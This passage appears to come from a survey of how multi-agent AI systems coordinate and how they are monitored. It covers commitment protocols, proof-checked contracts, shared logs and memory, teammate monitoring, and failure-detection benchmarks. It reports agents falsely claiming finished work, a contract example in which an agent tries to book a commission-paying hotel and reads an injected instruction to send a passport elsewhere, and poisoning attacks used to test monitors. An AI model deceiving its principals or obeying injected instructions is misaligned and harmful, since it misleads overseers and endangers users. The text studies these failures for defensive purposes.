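Their agents work in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things. In one example, agent A knows that somebody has ordered a crafting table, and agent B knows which of them must make it. A should hand over wooden planks if B is making the table, or the finished table if A is making it.

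- Proposal. A states what it will do and what it wants B to do afterwards, in a compact notation.
- Response. B can carry out the request as it stands. In another version of the protocol, B can accept, reject or make a counteroffer, and A then revises its proposal.
- Commitment. Software checks that the two parts agree on who does what, which items change hands, and in what order. If they do, it records a commitment.
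- Receipt. Once A has handed over the planks, the software looks in B's inventory to confirm that they arrived.
- Fulfilment. The software checks that the finished table is where B promised to put it.

Zhu and colleagues write $C(d,c,p,q)$ for a commitment in which $d$ owes $c$ the result $q$ once $p$ is true. If $H$ is the verified handover and $T$ is the final result, the agents' obligations are

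$$C(A,B,\top,H) \quad\text{and}\quad C(B,A,H,T).$$

The symbol $\top$ means "always true", so A's obligation is unconditional. B has no obligation until it has the planks. The software records the handover as an event, so A's promise still counts as kept after B uses up the planks.

The main benefit of the compact notation was speed. Small models trained for these tasks succeeded in all 128 test cases with either the notation or ordinary conversation, but the median time to reach a commitment was 2.3 seconds with the notation and 7.1 seconds with conversation. A longer structured format with the same information also took 7.1 seconds, so the saving came from brevity rather than structure. Whole tasks took only 17% less time because the agents spent most of each task acting in the game. A larger model, DeepSeek, succeeded in 768 of 768 trials with the notation and 766 of 768 with conversation,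 but conversation required 2.8 times as much output.

Committing to several steps at once also helped agents on kinds of task that the small models hadn't seen in training. These agents succeeded 98.1% of the time, compared with 91.3% for agents that committed to one step at a time.

Agents can keep a promise and still fail the task if they promised the wrong thing. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues deliberately gave A the wrong feedback about who should do the crafting. The agents formed 403 commitments in 480 trials and fulfilled all of them, but completed the original task in none of the trials. In another experiment, agents had to work out the assignment from a written description. In 2,181 of the 2,198 failures that occurred after a commitment had formed, the agents carried out the wrong assignment as promised. The other 17 failures came from problems during execution.

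These experiments used pairs of agents with reliable messages and a fixed list of skills, in a world that didn't change by itself. Most software tasks have no inventory to inspect, but a coding agent could still promise something equally easy to check, such as a function that has a specified name and inputs and passes a particular test.

### Proving that an action keeps the agreement

Checking a promise afterwards is too late if the agent has already charged a customer twice. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes that an agent prove that each action respects an agreement before software carries it out.

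In the running example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. Under the contract, the agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent runs inside a sealed environment called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through the contract's tools. Each time the agent tries to use a tool, the Airlock works out what the agent must prove, checks the formal proof it supplies, and runs the tool only if the proof is correct.

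Let $C(s)$ mean that state $s$ satisfies the contract, and let $\mathrm{View}(s)$ be what the agent can see in that state. The contract also includes a model of each tool, in which $D(s,s')$ means that the action could lead from $s$ to $s'$, either along the way or at the end. If the agent currently sees $v$, it has to prove that

$$\forall s:\ \big(\mathrm{View}(s)=v \wedge C(s)\big)\Rightarrow \Big(\exists s'\, D(s,s') \;\wedge\; \forall s'\,\big(D(s,s')\Rightarrow C(s')\big)\Big).$$

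The formula requires every possible result of the action to satisfy the contract, starting from any state that satisfies the contract and looks to the agent like the current one. The $\exists$ part blocks actions that the model doesn't cover, which would otherwise pass because the model lists no bad results for them. The full version also accounts for changes that happen while the agent prepares its proof.

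Heng's condition for acting on incomplete information has the same structure. If no useful action passes, the agent has to find out more first.

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that tries to cheat. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating, so no proof exists and the Airlock blocks the booking. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, and when it asks again, it gets the same recorded 5. Later, it downloads an email with instructions to send the passport to an unapproved address, and the Airlock blocks that too. Neither action can satisfy the contract, so the Airlock doesn't have to recognise the conflict of interest or the malicious email.

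The contract protects the agency too. The Airlock holds a payment of 300 euros and releases it when the agent proves that the bookings are confirmed and the visa is granted, so the family can't withhold the money at that point. If the consulate refuses the visa or the contract expires, the family gets a refund.

Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the contract's conditions hold at every moment, even if the agent is malicious, and checked their proofs by computer. The theorem assumes that the proof checker is correct, that the models of the tools cover everything the tools can do, and that the Airlock and its automatic controls work as specified. The guarantee protects people in practice only if the Airlock's records also match reality. For example, a budget clause offers little protection if a hotel can add charges that the model leaves out.

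Some things are hard or impossible to put into such a contract:

- Judgements, such as whether a hotel suits a family. The parties can appoint an expert, for instance a particular model with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its verdict as true. But a hotel could write its description to please that model.
- Requirements that nobody thought to include. A contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match.
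- The interests of outsiders. Two parties can use an enforceable contract to cooperate in harming someone else.

An agent may also fail to find a proof in time, even for a safe action. Ciliberto and colleagues haven't yet measured how often this would happen or how much would be lost when it did. Their paper covers one agent under one contract, so it doesn't show how to enforce a limit that a team shares.

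### Agreements between organisations

A common record is harder to arrange when the agents work for different organisations. In *From Conversations to Commitments*, Eberhardt and Habiba (2026) study an airline that needs 300 hotel rooms for stranded passengers. They designed a system in which each message carries a digital signature showing which account sent it. Each acceptance refers to the exact version of the offer, so a hotel can't revise the terms and treat an earlier acceptance as still valid.

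A signed acceptance doesn't show that the airline has the money or that the hotel has the rooms. So the airline's software sets aside enough money to cover the booking's maximum cost before it sends an acceptance. The hotel's software then either confirms the booking and allocates the rooms in one step, or closes the offer permanently.

Suppose the deadline passes and the airline has heard nothing. The hotel may have confirmed in time and the message may be late, so the airline must keep the money reserved until it learns the outcome. If it released the money and spent it on other rooms, it could then discover that it owed for both bookings. Like the two generals, the airline can't infer the outcome from silence, so avoiding this risk means waiting.

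Confidentiality removes much of the benefit of a common record. When three competing hotels make offers, none may see the others' prices or the airline's budget, so each sees only its own exchange with the airline, as it would with ordinary private messages. Only the airline can see how the three deals fit together. A common record might still help the airline's auditors or an agent that joins late, but Eberhardt and Habiba haven't measured this benefit. They built a working version of the messaging part but have only designed the payment and reservation controls.

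Even the permitted messages can reveal secrets. If one hotel offers rooms at 580 dirhams and the airline then asks another hotel for 560, the second hotel can infer something about its competitor's price. Software that checks only whether a message has the right form will not catch this.

### The party that keeps the record

Most shared records depend on central software to control what goes in. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) describes a protocol for people and agents who work together, which uses a coordinator for this purpose. The coordinator checks that a sender has the authority for its message, applies the workspace's rules, and adds accepted messages to a log. It must update the state of the work and the log together, so that neither can change without the other.

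Each log entry can include a hash of the previous entry, a short code computed from that entry's contents. If anyone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one in the next entry. Participants can also sign their messages so that a dishonest coordinator can't forge them. If the coordinator leaves a message out of the log, a participant that kept a copy can show that it is missing.

But a coordinator could still show different histories to different parties, which is Byzantine behaviour. Shahid and colleagues suggest guarding against this by registering the log with an outside service that the coordinator's operator doesn't control. Signatures and outside registration are optional in CHAP, and the parties in a basic installation have to trust the coordinator.

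Nobody can add to the record while the coordinator is down. A second coordinator can serve as a backup, but if the two lose contact, each may continue its own log. The hashes will show that the logs have diverged, and people must then decide how to combine them.

In *CoordX Types* (2026), every party checks the messages itself instead of relying on a gateway. *LogAct* (2026) lets trusted checking programs audit untrusted agents through a common log. The classical way to tolerate $F$ Byzantine members is to run $3F+1$ copies, which *LogAct* rejects as too expensive for agents. Developers also have no good way to know $F$, the number of their agents that might misbehave.

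Recording refusals as well as accepted actions is useful. In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026), a single agent accepts or refuses every proposal. When it refuses one, it logs which rule the proposal would have broken. An auditor can then see both what the other agents did and what they tried to do.

None of these logs guarantees that an entry is true. CHAP can show that a person approved a document, but not that they read it. It can record an agent's citation without showing that the cited source exists. Very detailed logs can also expose private information, so Shahid and colleagues recommend storing sensitive material elsewhere and keeping only a reference and a hash in the log.

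### Errors that spread through a shared memory

Many teams also keep a shared memory, where agents store facts and lessons for one another. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identifies four ways in which this can fail. In the online shop, they might look like this:

- Unauthorised leakage. The agent that writes advertisements can read customers' addresses.
- Stale propagation. An agent stores a price, and others keep using it after the price changes.
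- Persisting contradictions. One entry says that prices include tax and another says that they don't, and both remain active.
- Lost provenance. Agents summarise one another's entries until nobody can tell where a claim came from.

The proposed remedy is to label each entry with its source, who may read it, whether a newer entry has replaced it, and how far it may spread. These labels help agents find and withdraw an error once someone notices it.

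Before then, a shared memory can spread an error faster than messages would. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory, reports that malicious content spreads more readily among agents that share a memory than among agents with separate ones. It also describes "memory contagion", in which biased evaluations in stored records influence agents that later use the same memory. The research it cites found no level of contamination low enough to be safe, even under ideal conditions for consolidating the memories.

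Separate contexts slow the spread of errors, but they also allow the disagreements that a shared record is meant to prevent. Developers can reduce the risk of shared errors by having some agents check important entries against the original source. Suppose agent A wrongly records that prices include tax, and every other agent reads the entry. Comparing the agents' beliefs will not reveal the mistake because they all agree, but an agent can still find it by checking how the shop calculates prices.

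## Detecting disagreement by watching teammates' actions

A shared record helps only if agents keep it up to date, and an agent that has missed a change doesn't know there is anything to update. Its teammates may still notice from its actions that it is following a different plan. Researchers at the University of Southern California studied this kind of detection in the late 1990s, after the simulated helicopter pilots they had built for military training kept failing in unforeseen ways.

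*Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2000) describes a team of three pilots, a scout and two attackers, flying to a landmark. The attackers were supposed to land there and wait while the scout flew ahead to look for the enemy. One attacker's sensor failed, so it didn't notice the landmark and kept following the scout. On another mission, an attacker never received the scout's call to join it and stayed on the ground indefinitely.

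The researchers collected dozens of such reports, and the agents didn't notice the problem in any of them. Each agent heard nothing to the contrary, so it assumed its teammates were still acting with it. People watching the simulation usually spotted the failure quickly, even when they didn't know its cause, because they could see one helicopter land and another fly away.

### Checking the team as well as the task

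The pilots already monitored their own progress by looking for the landmark, and each was ready to change plans on seeing it. The attacker with the broken sensor had not seen the landmark, so it followed its rules correctly and kept flying. It could not find its error by checking its progress again, because it would have used the same sensor.

In socially attentive monitoring, an agent checks whether the relationships that should hold between teammates do hold. The most important is that everyone is following the same team plan, as theories of joint intention require. Kaminka and Tambe, in *I'm OK, You're OK, We're OK*, use the example of a convoy. An observer can see that two cars are heading in different directions much more easily than it can verify each driver's route. A driver who misses a road sign can also infer that it was there when all the other cars turn.

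Agents that monitor each other this way still need to check their progress. If the scout never finds the enemy, all three pilots stay in the waiting plan forever, and the mission fails even though they agree.

### How a pilot detects a mismatch

The method needs a library of plans, arranged as a tree. The whole mission is at the top, with four team plans below it. All three pilots should switch between team plans together. Individual actions are below the team plans and depend on a pilot's role. Each plan also has conditions for starting and ending it.

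| Team plan | What an attacker does | What the scout does |
|---|---|---|
| Fly in formation | Flies | Flies |
| Wait at the landmark | Lands | Flies ahead |
| Halt on orders from headquarters | Lands | Lands |
| Join the scout | Flies | Lands |

A pilot monitors its teammates in five steps.

1. It observes what each teammate is doing.
2. It marks every plan in the library that could explain each action.
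3. It picks one possible plan for each teammate, which gives it a hypothesis about the whole team.
4. It compares the plans from the top of the tree downwards. A difference between team plans is a disagreement, while a difference between individual actions may only reflect the pilots' roles.
5. If it finds a disagreement, it looks for a difference in beliefs that would explain it.

Suppose the attacker that missed the landmark sees the other attacker land. Landing fits both waiting and halting, but not flying in formation, so the two attackers must be following different team plans. The first attacker has detected a disagreement without knowing which plan its teammate has chosen.

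To explain the disagreement, it does have to choose. Flying in formation ends when a pilot sees the enemy, reaches the landmark or receives an order to halt. The first attacker knows that it believes none of these has happened. If it takes its teammate to be waiting, it can infer that the teammate believes they have reached the landmark and has not yet heard from the scout. The two sets of beliefs are

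$$B_1=\{\neg\text{landmark},\ \neg\text{enemy},\ \neg\text{halt order}\},\qquad B_2=\{\text{landmark},\ \neg\text{scout's message}\}.$$

They contradict each other only about the landmark. The first attacker can now adopt its teammate's belief and land, or ask about it.

If the monitoring pilot had thought its teammate was halting, it would have attributed the disagreement to an order that headquarters never gave. In Kaminka and Tambe's tests, the diagnosis failed whenever the monitoring pilot inferred the wrong plan for its teammate, although it still detected the disagreement. An alarm from this method is therefore much better evidence that the agents disagree than that the diagnosis is correct.

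### Optimistic and pessimistic monitors

Ambiguity can also hide a disagreement. The scout flies both in formation and when the others are waiting, so an attacker that sees it flying can't tell which plan it is following. The attacker needs a rule for choosing among the hypotheses, and Kaminka and Tambe rank them by coherence:

$$\text{coherence}=\frac{\text{number of agents}}{\text{number of different plans among them}} .$$

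Three pilots have a coherence of 3 if they all follow one plan, and 1 if each follows a different plan. An optimistic monitor picks the most coherent hypothesis that fits what it sees, while a pessimistic monitor picks the least coherent one that fits.

There are eight possible combinations of pilots missing the landmark, and the researchers tested all of them.

| Who missed the landmark | Do the pilots disagree? | Optimistic attacker 1 | Pessimistic attacker 1 | Optimistic scout |
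|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No | No alarm | False alarm | No alarm |
| Attacker 1 | Yes | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Attacker 2 | Yes | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Both attackers | Yes | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Scout | Yes | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Attacker 1 and scout | Yes | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Attacker 2 and scout | Yes | Detected | Detected | Detected |
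| All three | No | No alarm | False alarm | No alarm |

As an optimist, attacker 1 raised no false alarms but missed two of the six disagreements, both times assuming that the flying scout was following the same plan as the attackers. As a pessimist, it raised an alarm in all eight cases, so it caught every disagreement, but its alarms didn't distinguish disagreement from agreement on these missions.

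Kaminka and Tambe proved that this trade-off is general, provided that the true plan is always among those the monitor considers. If all the teammates agree, at least one hypothesis of full agreement fits the observations. The optimist picks such a hypothesis, so it is sound, meaning that it never raises a false alarm. If they disagree, at least one hypothesis of disagreement fits, so the pessimist is complete, meaning that it always raises an alarm when there is a disagreement.

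No fixed rule for ranking hypotheses by coherence can catch every disagreement and never raise a false alarm. Suppose a teammate would act in exactly the same way under two plans, and the monitor is following one of them. The monitor sees the same actions whichever plan the teammate is following, so it must reach the same verdict in both cases, and in one of them it is wrong. Heng's condition for acting on incomplete information rests on the same argument.

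A single monitor can do better by using both readings. If even the optimistic reading shows a disagreement, there is one, and if even the pessimistic reading shows none, there is none. If the readings differ, the monitor has to ask its teammates. In the eight cases above, attacker 1 would have been certain in four and had to ask in the other four. This central monitor has to watch the whole team and consider two hypotheses at a time. It is complete, but it is sound only if it checks its doubtful alarms.

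### Why several simple monitors do better

When the scout also monitored the team, it detected both of the disagreements that attacker 1 had missed. If both attackers miss the landmark, the scout is following the waiting plan but sees them still in the air, which is inconsistent with that plan. If only the scout misses it, the scout is still flying in formation when it sees the attackers land, which they wouldn't do if they were also flying in formation.

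In general, if all the pilots monitor one another optimistically, each disagreement is detected by at least one of them and nobody raises a false alarm. They don't need to use the pessimistic reading or to send messages to check their alarms. Each pilot knows its own plan for certain, so the team has more facts to compare than any single pilot does.

Kaminka and Tambe call an agent a key agent for two plans if nobody watching it could confuse one with the other. If $M(A,B/P)$ is the set of plans that $A$ considers possible when $B$ is following $P$, then $B$ is a key agent for $P_1$ and $P_2$ when

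$$M(A,B/P_1)\cap M(A,B/P_2)=\varnothing\quad\text{for every observer } A .$$

They proved that distributed monitoring is both sound and complete under these conditions:

- All members should be following the same team plan at any given time. Subteams with plans of their own need separate treatment.
- Every pair of team plans has at least one key agent.
- Every member watches the key agents.
- The true plan is always among those that a monitor considers.
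- Every monitor is optimistic.

To see why the team detects every disagreement, suppose some members follow $P_1$ and others follow $P_2$, and take a key agent for that pair. If the key agent follows $P_1$, the members following $P_2$ see it act in a way that doesn't fit their plan. If it follows $P_2$, the members following $P_1$ notice instead. If it follows some other plan, its behaviour can't fit both $P_1$ and $P_2$, so at least one of the two groups notices.

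The helicopter team meets the second condition because no two rows in the table of plans are the same. But each of the three pilots is a key agent for some pair of plans, so watching only the key agents did not reduce the monitoring needed in these tests. It does reduce monitoring in larger teams where only a few members act distinctively.

The theorem also guarantees only that at least one agent will detect the disagreement. An attacker may detect one that the scout can't, and it then has to warn the scout, perhaps over the same radio whose failure caused the disagreement.

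### How many teammates to watch

In a large team, no agent can watch all the others. The links between watchers and watched must still connect the whole team, because an agent that watches nobody and that nobody watches can stray unnoticed. *Detecting Disagreements in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Teams* (Kaminka, 2008) proved that a team can detect disagreements with much less watching than the earlier theorem required. The key agents for a pair of plans must all watch one another, but every other agent needs to watch only one key agent. The proof assumes that an agent's behaviour looks the same to every observer.

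In a team of 100 with five key agents for some pair of plans, there are 9,900 links if everyone watches everyone else, and 495 if everyone watches only the key agents. Under the newer result, 115 links are enough, with one for each of the 95 ordinary agents and 20 among the key agents.

Kaminka reconstructed who could see whom in thousands of situations from simulated robot soccer, and found that the players met the conditions for only about 5% of a game. A player could typically see two or three key agents, so the key agents couldn't all watch one another. He conjectured, without proof, that it would be enough for each key agent to watch, or be watched by, one other. More than 70% of the situations met that condition.

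A central monitor can also watch only the key agents. It will detect every disagreement that it would have detected by watching the whole team optimistically, though it will still miss some. Kaminka and Bowling point out that every member may be a key agent, so in the worst case the monitor may have to watch everyone.

An agent can also become a key agent by announcing its plan, which removes the ambiguity about which plan it is following. Designers can often work out in advance which pairs of plans look alike to an observer, and require an announcement only when some teammates could be following one plan while others follow the other.

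### Detecting disagreement in teams of thousands

The other obstacle in a large team is the number of hypotheses. If each of 20 teammates could be following either of two plans, there are more than a million combinations. In general, $N$ agents with $L$ possible plans each have up to $L^N$ combinations. But the number of combinations in which everyone agrees grows only with the number of plans.

Kaminka and Bowling's algorithm, YOYO, tracks only the combinations of plans in which the agents agree. It uses one tree of plans for the whole team and a second tree that lists the subteams and the plans each may follow. For each observation, it marks every plan as matching or not matching and passes these marks up the tree. If every plan open to a team ends up with both marks, no single plan fits all the team's members, and YOYO reports a disagreement.

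Suppose the referee stops a soccer game and the players should stand still, but one forward doesn't hear and keeps running at the goal. The players standing still fit only the "interruption" plan, and the forward fits only the "play" plan. Each plan is now marked as fitting some players and not fitting others, so the team disagrees. When the game is on, a forward can attack while a defender defends without setting off an alarm, because the second tree gives their subteams different plans.

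YOYO's running time grows in proportion to the number of agents. In Kaminka's tests on teams of up to 3,000 simulated agents, the older method took hundreds of seconds for the largest teams, and YOYO was about a thousand times faster. When every action had only one explanation, the two methods took almost the same time, so YOYO's advantage comes mainly from how it handles ambiguous actions.

The tradeoff is that YOYO can detect that a team disagrees, but not which members are involved or how much they disagree, so somebody has to investigate. It is also optimistic, so when only one agent runs it, it raises no false alarms but can miss disagreements.

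### Overhearing routine messages

When agents run on separate computers, their messages may be their only visible actions. *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing* (Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes Overseer, a system for monitoring a team of 11 to 20 agents that simulated the evacuation of civilians. Four research groups had built the agents separately, and the agents ran in different parts of the country. In trial runs, the operators sometimes had to telephone one another in a hurry to find out whether the team was still working.

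The agents could have reported to a monitor, but this would have meant modifying all of them and sending many more messages. In a 15-minute run, 11 agents normally exchanged about 100 messages. Announcing every change of plan would have taken about 2,000, and regular status reports about 50,000.

Overseer monitored the 100 messages that the agents were sending anyway. When an agent announced that it had started or finished a step, Overseer treated the announcement as certain. Between messages, it estimated the agent's progress from the average length of each step. If a step lasts $1/\lambda$ units of time on average, the chance that it ends in the next unit is $1-e^{-\lambda}$.

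Tracking each agent separately in this way gave an average accuracy below 4%. The team sent only about one message for every 20 changes of state, and step lengths varied too much for their averages to give a reliable estimate of an agent's state between messages. When Overseer also used information about the team's structure, its average accuracy rose to 84%. Novice human monitors averaged about 60%, and experts did about as well as Overseer.

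Most of the improvement came from treating a message as evidence about its receivers as well as its sender. If one member of the transport group announces that it has begun loading, the others have probably begun too. Silence is also evidence. Suppose a team moves from one step to the next with probability $\pi$, and some member announces the move with probability $\mu$. If Overseer intercepts no message, it gives that move a weight of $(1-\mu)\pi$. When somebody always announces the move, $\mu=1$ and the weight is zero, so silence means the team hasn't moved on yet. Overseer could learn which moves the team announces from the messages in earlier runs.

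Kaminka and colleagues obtained this accuracy by assuming that the agents were truthful and usually coordinated successfully. These assumptions are reasonable for following a team's progress but less suitable for detecting a loss of coordination, because Overseer fills the gaps between messages by assuming that the agents are still coordinated. If a transport agent misses the announcement about loading, Overseer will at first infer that it is loading with the others.

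### Language-model agents have no plan library

All the guarantees hold only if the monitor's list of plans includes what the agents are doing. Kaminka notes that YOYO is meant for a closed system with a manageable set of plans. A language-model agent can invent an unlisted plan, and then even an optimistic monitor can raise false alarms. Suppose A and B, the coding agents from the online shop, agree to replace `get_price` with an outside pricing service, but the monitor's list contains only the old and new versions of the function. If A's edits resemble one version and B's the other, the monitor reports a disagreement that doesn't exist.

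A language model could generate plans that might explain an agent's log, so a monitor would not need a fixed list of plans. But nobody could prove that the generated plans always included the agent's actual plan, so developers would have to measure how often the monitor was wrong, as they do with other language-model judges.

They could also keep the list short and let the harness enforce it. The original method required agreement only on team plans and let each pilot choose its own actions below that level. A harness could likewise require every coding agent to be in one of a few declared stages, such as agreeing on the functions, writing code or merging, and leave the work within each stage open. Comparing the declared stages would then be simple. This wouldn't catch the disagreement over whether prices include tax, because both agents would be in the same stage. Somebody would have to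 foresee that choice and add it to the list.

The idea of a key agent is useful even without the theorem. A could detect the disagreement before the merge when B writes `get_price(item)`, because that call fits only the old version of the function. Watching B lay out the invoice page or run its tests wouldn't help, since those actions fit either version. A must be able to see B's edits and must check the calls to the function it changed. The agents in CooperBench could not see each other's edits. A harness could reduce how much A has to read by showing it only the lines with those calls.

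Announcements are less dependable with language models than Kaminka and colleagues assumed. In CooperBench, for example, agents falsely reported that they had finished work. A monitor should therefore give more weight to a recorded edit or tool call than to what an agent says about it.

Copies of one model may also make the same mistake at the same time, like the three pilots who all flew past the landmark. A teammate that runs a different model or uses different sources of information is more likely to notice the mistake.

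Some teams need their members to follow different plans. The helicopters were sometimes supposed to avoid firing at the same moment, so Kaminka and Tambe treated matching plans between two pilots as a failure. This reverses the effects of optimism and pessimism, so assuming that the pilots' plans match catches every clash but causes false alarms. The same check would suit agents that should be working on separate tasks, such as the game-building agents that each started an "mvp-game-loop".

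Developers can also use the method after a run, when the logs show what each agent was doing and the monitor has less to infer. Kaminka and Tambe measured how long their soccer players took to agree again after one of them changed plans. In a game of 6,000 time steps, the group around the goal in their 1997 team took an average of 32.8 steps without messages and 5.8 with them. For the 1998 team, whose players were better at perceiving the field, the figures were 13.3 and 3.7. Losing communication also made a statistically significant difference to the 1997 team's scores, but not to the 1998 team's. A harness that logs each agent's stage could compute the same measure for a team of language models, and developers could check whether a new message rule or a shared workspace shortens the time agents spend following conflicting plans.

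## Finding departures in the logs of language-model teams

Without a fixed list of plans, a monitor of language-model agents has to work from their log of messages, tool calls and results.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a list of failures, called MAST, by reading logs without choosing categories beforehand. Six experts studied 150 logs from five open-source systems, noted what went wrong, and grouped their notes until further reading turned up nothing new. The logs averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them.

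The researchers then checked whether different people would apply the categories in the same way. Three annotators separately labelled five logs, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions, and they did this three times with different logs. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of labels on which the annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. These annotators had spent about ten hours resolving their disagreements, so newcomers would probably agree less. Kappa was 0.79 on logs from two systems that were not used to build the list.

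Reading logs by hand is slow, so the researchers had OpenAI's o1 model label a larger set of 1,642 logs from seven systems. Given some worked examples, o1 matched the human labels 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would produce about 74% agreement, because most failures are absent from most logs. The model missed about a quarter of the failures that people had found.

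The latest version of the paper gives these shares.

| Group | Failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design, 44.2% | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying an assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Losing earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents, 32.4% | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
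| | Guessing instead of asking | 6.8% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Checking the result, 23.5% | Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| | Checking partly or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |

Ignored input and withheld information together make up less than 3% of these failures. In CooperBench, the largest group of failures came from agents ignoring work their partners had told them about. The tasks were different, but labelling may also explain some of the gap. Cemri and colleagues point out that a missing fact can look the same whether one agent withheld it, another ignored it, or the software cut it from the context. Several common failures, such as repeating steps, can also happen to an agent working alone. The shares are therefore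 a poor measure of how often teams lose a common task frame.

They also come from old models (GPT-4 and its variants, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama). The seven systems failed between 41% and 87% of their tasks, and current models would almost certainly do better. But later researchers still use the categories to describe what their own detectors can find.

Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone will not remove these failures. Their evidence comes partly from ChatDev, a simulated software company in which one agent could end a discussion without the chief executive agent's consent. Giving the chief executive the final say raised ChatDev's success rate by 9.4%. ChatDev's reviewers could also pass a chess program that compiled but had never been tested against the rules of chess. Checking the program against its overall purpose raised the success rate by 15.6%.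 Many tasks still failed after both changes.

### Comparing a run with normal ones

MAST helps developers describe a failure once they know about it. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-layer monitor that raises an alarm while the system is in use.

1. Logging. The software records when the application and each agent start and finish, along with every model call and tool call. It also saves the agents' text, the time they take and the number of tokens they use.
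2. Anomaly detection. Developers collect over 2,000 normal runs of an application and use them to train an autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. If $x$ is the data from a new run and $x'$ is the rebuilt version, the software raises an alarm when the difference $d(x,x')$ exceeds a threshold. One autoencoder uses timings and counts, another uses the text, and a third combines what the other two have learned.
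3. Explanation. A language-model agent classifies the anomaly and can dismiss it as harmless. Another agent traces events back to the first agent that introduced the problem.

The researchers tested this on small applications in which they provoked failures with attacks, misleading questions and poisoned data. Half of the test runs contained a failure. On average, the combined detector was right 75% of the time. It caught 77% of the failures and raised false alarms on 27% of the normal runs. Each decision took 0.057 seconds and used no tokens, while the fastest language-model judges took more than eight seconds.

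A 27% false alarm rate is a serious problem if failures are rare. If one run in 100 fails, about 97% of alarms will be false. The classifying agent reduced false alarms by roughly 60%, but even if it never dismissed a real failure, about 93% of the remaining alarms would be false. Developers could use LumiMAS to choose which runs to examine, but they should not let it stop a team automatically.

Accuracy also varied a lot with the type of failure. The combined detector was right 94% of the time when a malicious website sent agents through an endless series of links, an attack that changes how long a run takes. It was right only 48% of the time when an attacker had poisoned stored documents, while the text-only detector was right 72% of the time.

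Language-model judges read the content of a log but can still miss false claims. Solomon and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge agents running on GPT-4o-mini, and it caught only 21% of the runs with hallucinations, in which an agent invents facts. Related models may accept the same false claims, but the researchers didn't compare judges from different model families, and a judge that could search the web still caught only 28%. The original judge did much better on biased answers, catching 93% of the runs that contained them.

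LumiMAS compares a run with earlier runs, so it can miss a mistake that the team always makes. If A and B in the online shop often changed functions without telling each other, the autoencoder would learn to treat this as normal. A new tool could set off alarms even when the agents were using it correctly, and Solomon and colleagues found that replacing a tool required retraining. Training takes minutes on a graphics processor, but developers also have to collect the normal runs. The method is therefore better suited to a service that repeats the same job than to a coding team whose projects keep changing.

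### Naming the agent and the step

Once developers know a run failed, they need to find out which agent caused the failure and at which step, a task researchers call failure attribution. This is hard partly because an agent can make a bad decision without producing an error message, and the effects may not appear until many steps later, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains. A later agent may also repeat an earlier agent's false claim, so the error appears at several points in the log.

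The best-known early benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs, and *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) notes that the decisive errors in these runs tend to come early. Its successor, *Who&When Pro*, has 12,326 failures with known causes. To create each failure, the researchers replay the beginning of a successful run exactly, insert an error, and let the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they keep a run only if the error turns success into failure.

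*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures that occurred naturally in three agent systems. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, also includes the instructions and messages each agent received. Given complete logs and the correct answer to the task, the paper's best method for reading logs identified the agent responsible for the failure 65.9% of the time, but the responsible step only 30.3%.

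Newer methods have improved much more on inserted errors than on natural ones. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple model to compare the entries within a failed run and pick the decisive one based on its words and word fragments. The table shows how often each method found the exact step. The last benchmark is a set of natural failures from Who&When, which the researchers took from CatchBench, a newer benchmark.

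| Benchmark | Failures | Average entries per run | Random choice | Best language model tested, without training on the benchmark | RecordRoute, trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro, text runs | Inserted | 6 | 31% | 62% | 89% |
| TraceElephant | Natural | 27 | 9% | 24% | 27% |
| Who&When, from CatchBench | Natural | 9 | 12% | 20% | 37% |

Runs with inserted errors are shorter, but that cannot explain the whole difference, because RecordRoute did far worse on natural runs that averaged only nine entries. It also trained on many more inserted errors than natural ones. Some of its success may come from recognising signs of the insertion. When Duan and colleagues hid the content words, so that RecordRoute could learn little about the task, it still found 87% of the inserted errors. On agent systems it had not seen in training, it found the right step 49% of the time, no more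 often than a rule that always picked the last step. The three language models in this comparison are small or old, so current ones may do better.

RecordRoute's second stage identifies the type of error. Given the same choice of agent and step, the model identified the agent, step and error type all correctly in 77% of runs when this stage read only the selected log entry, and in 69% when it read the whole log. The rest of the log contains consequences of the error, which can mislead a classifier.

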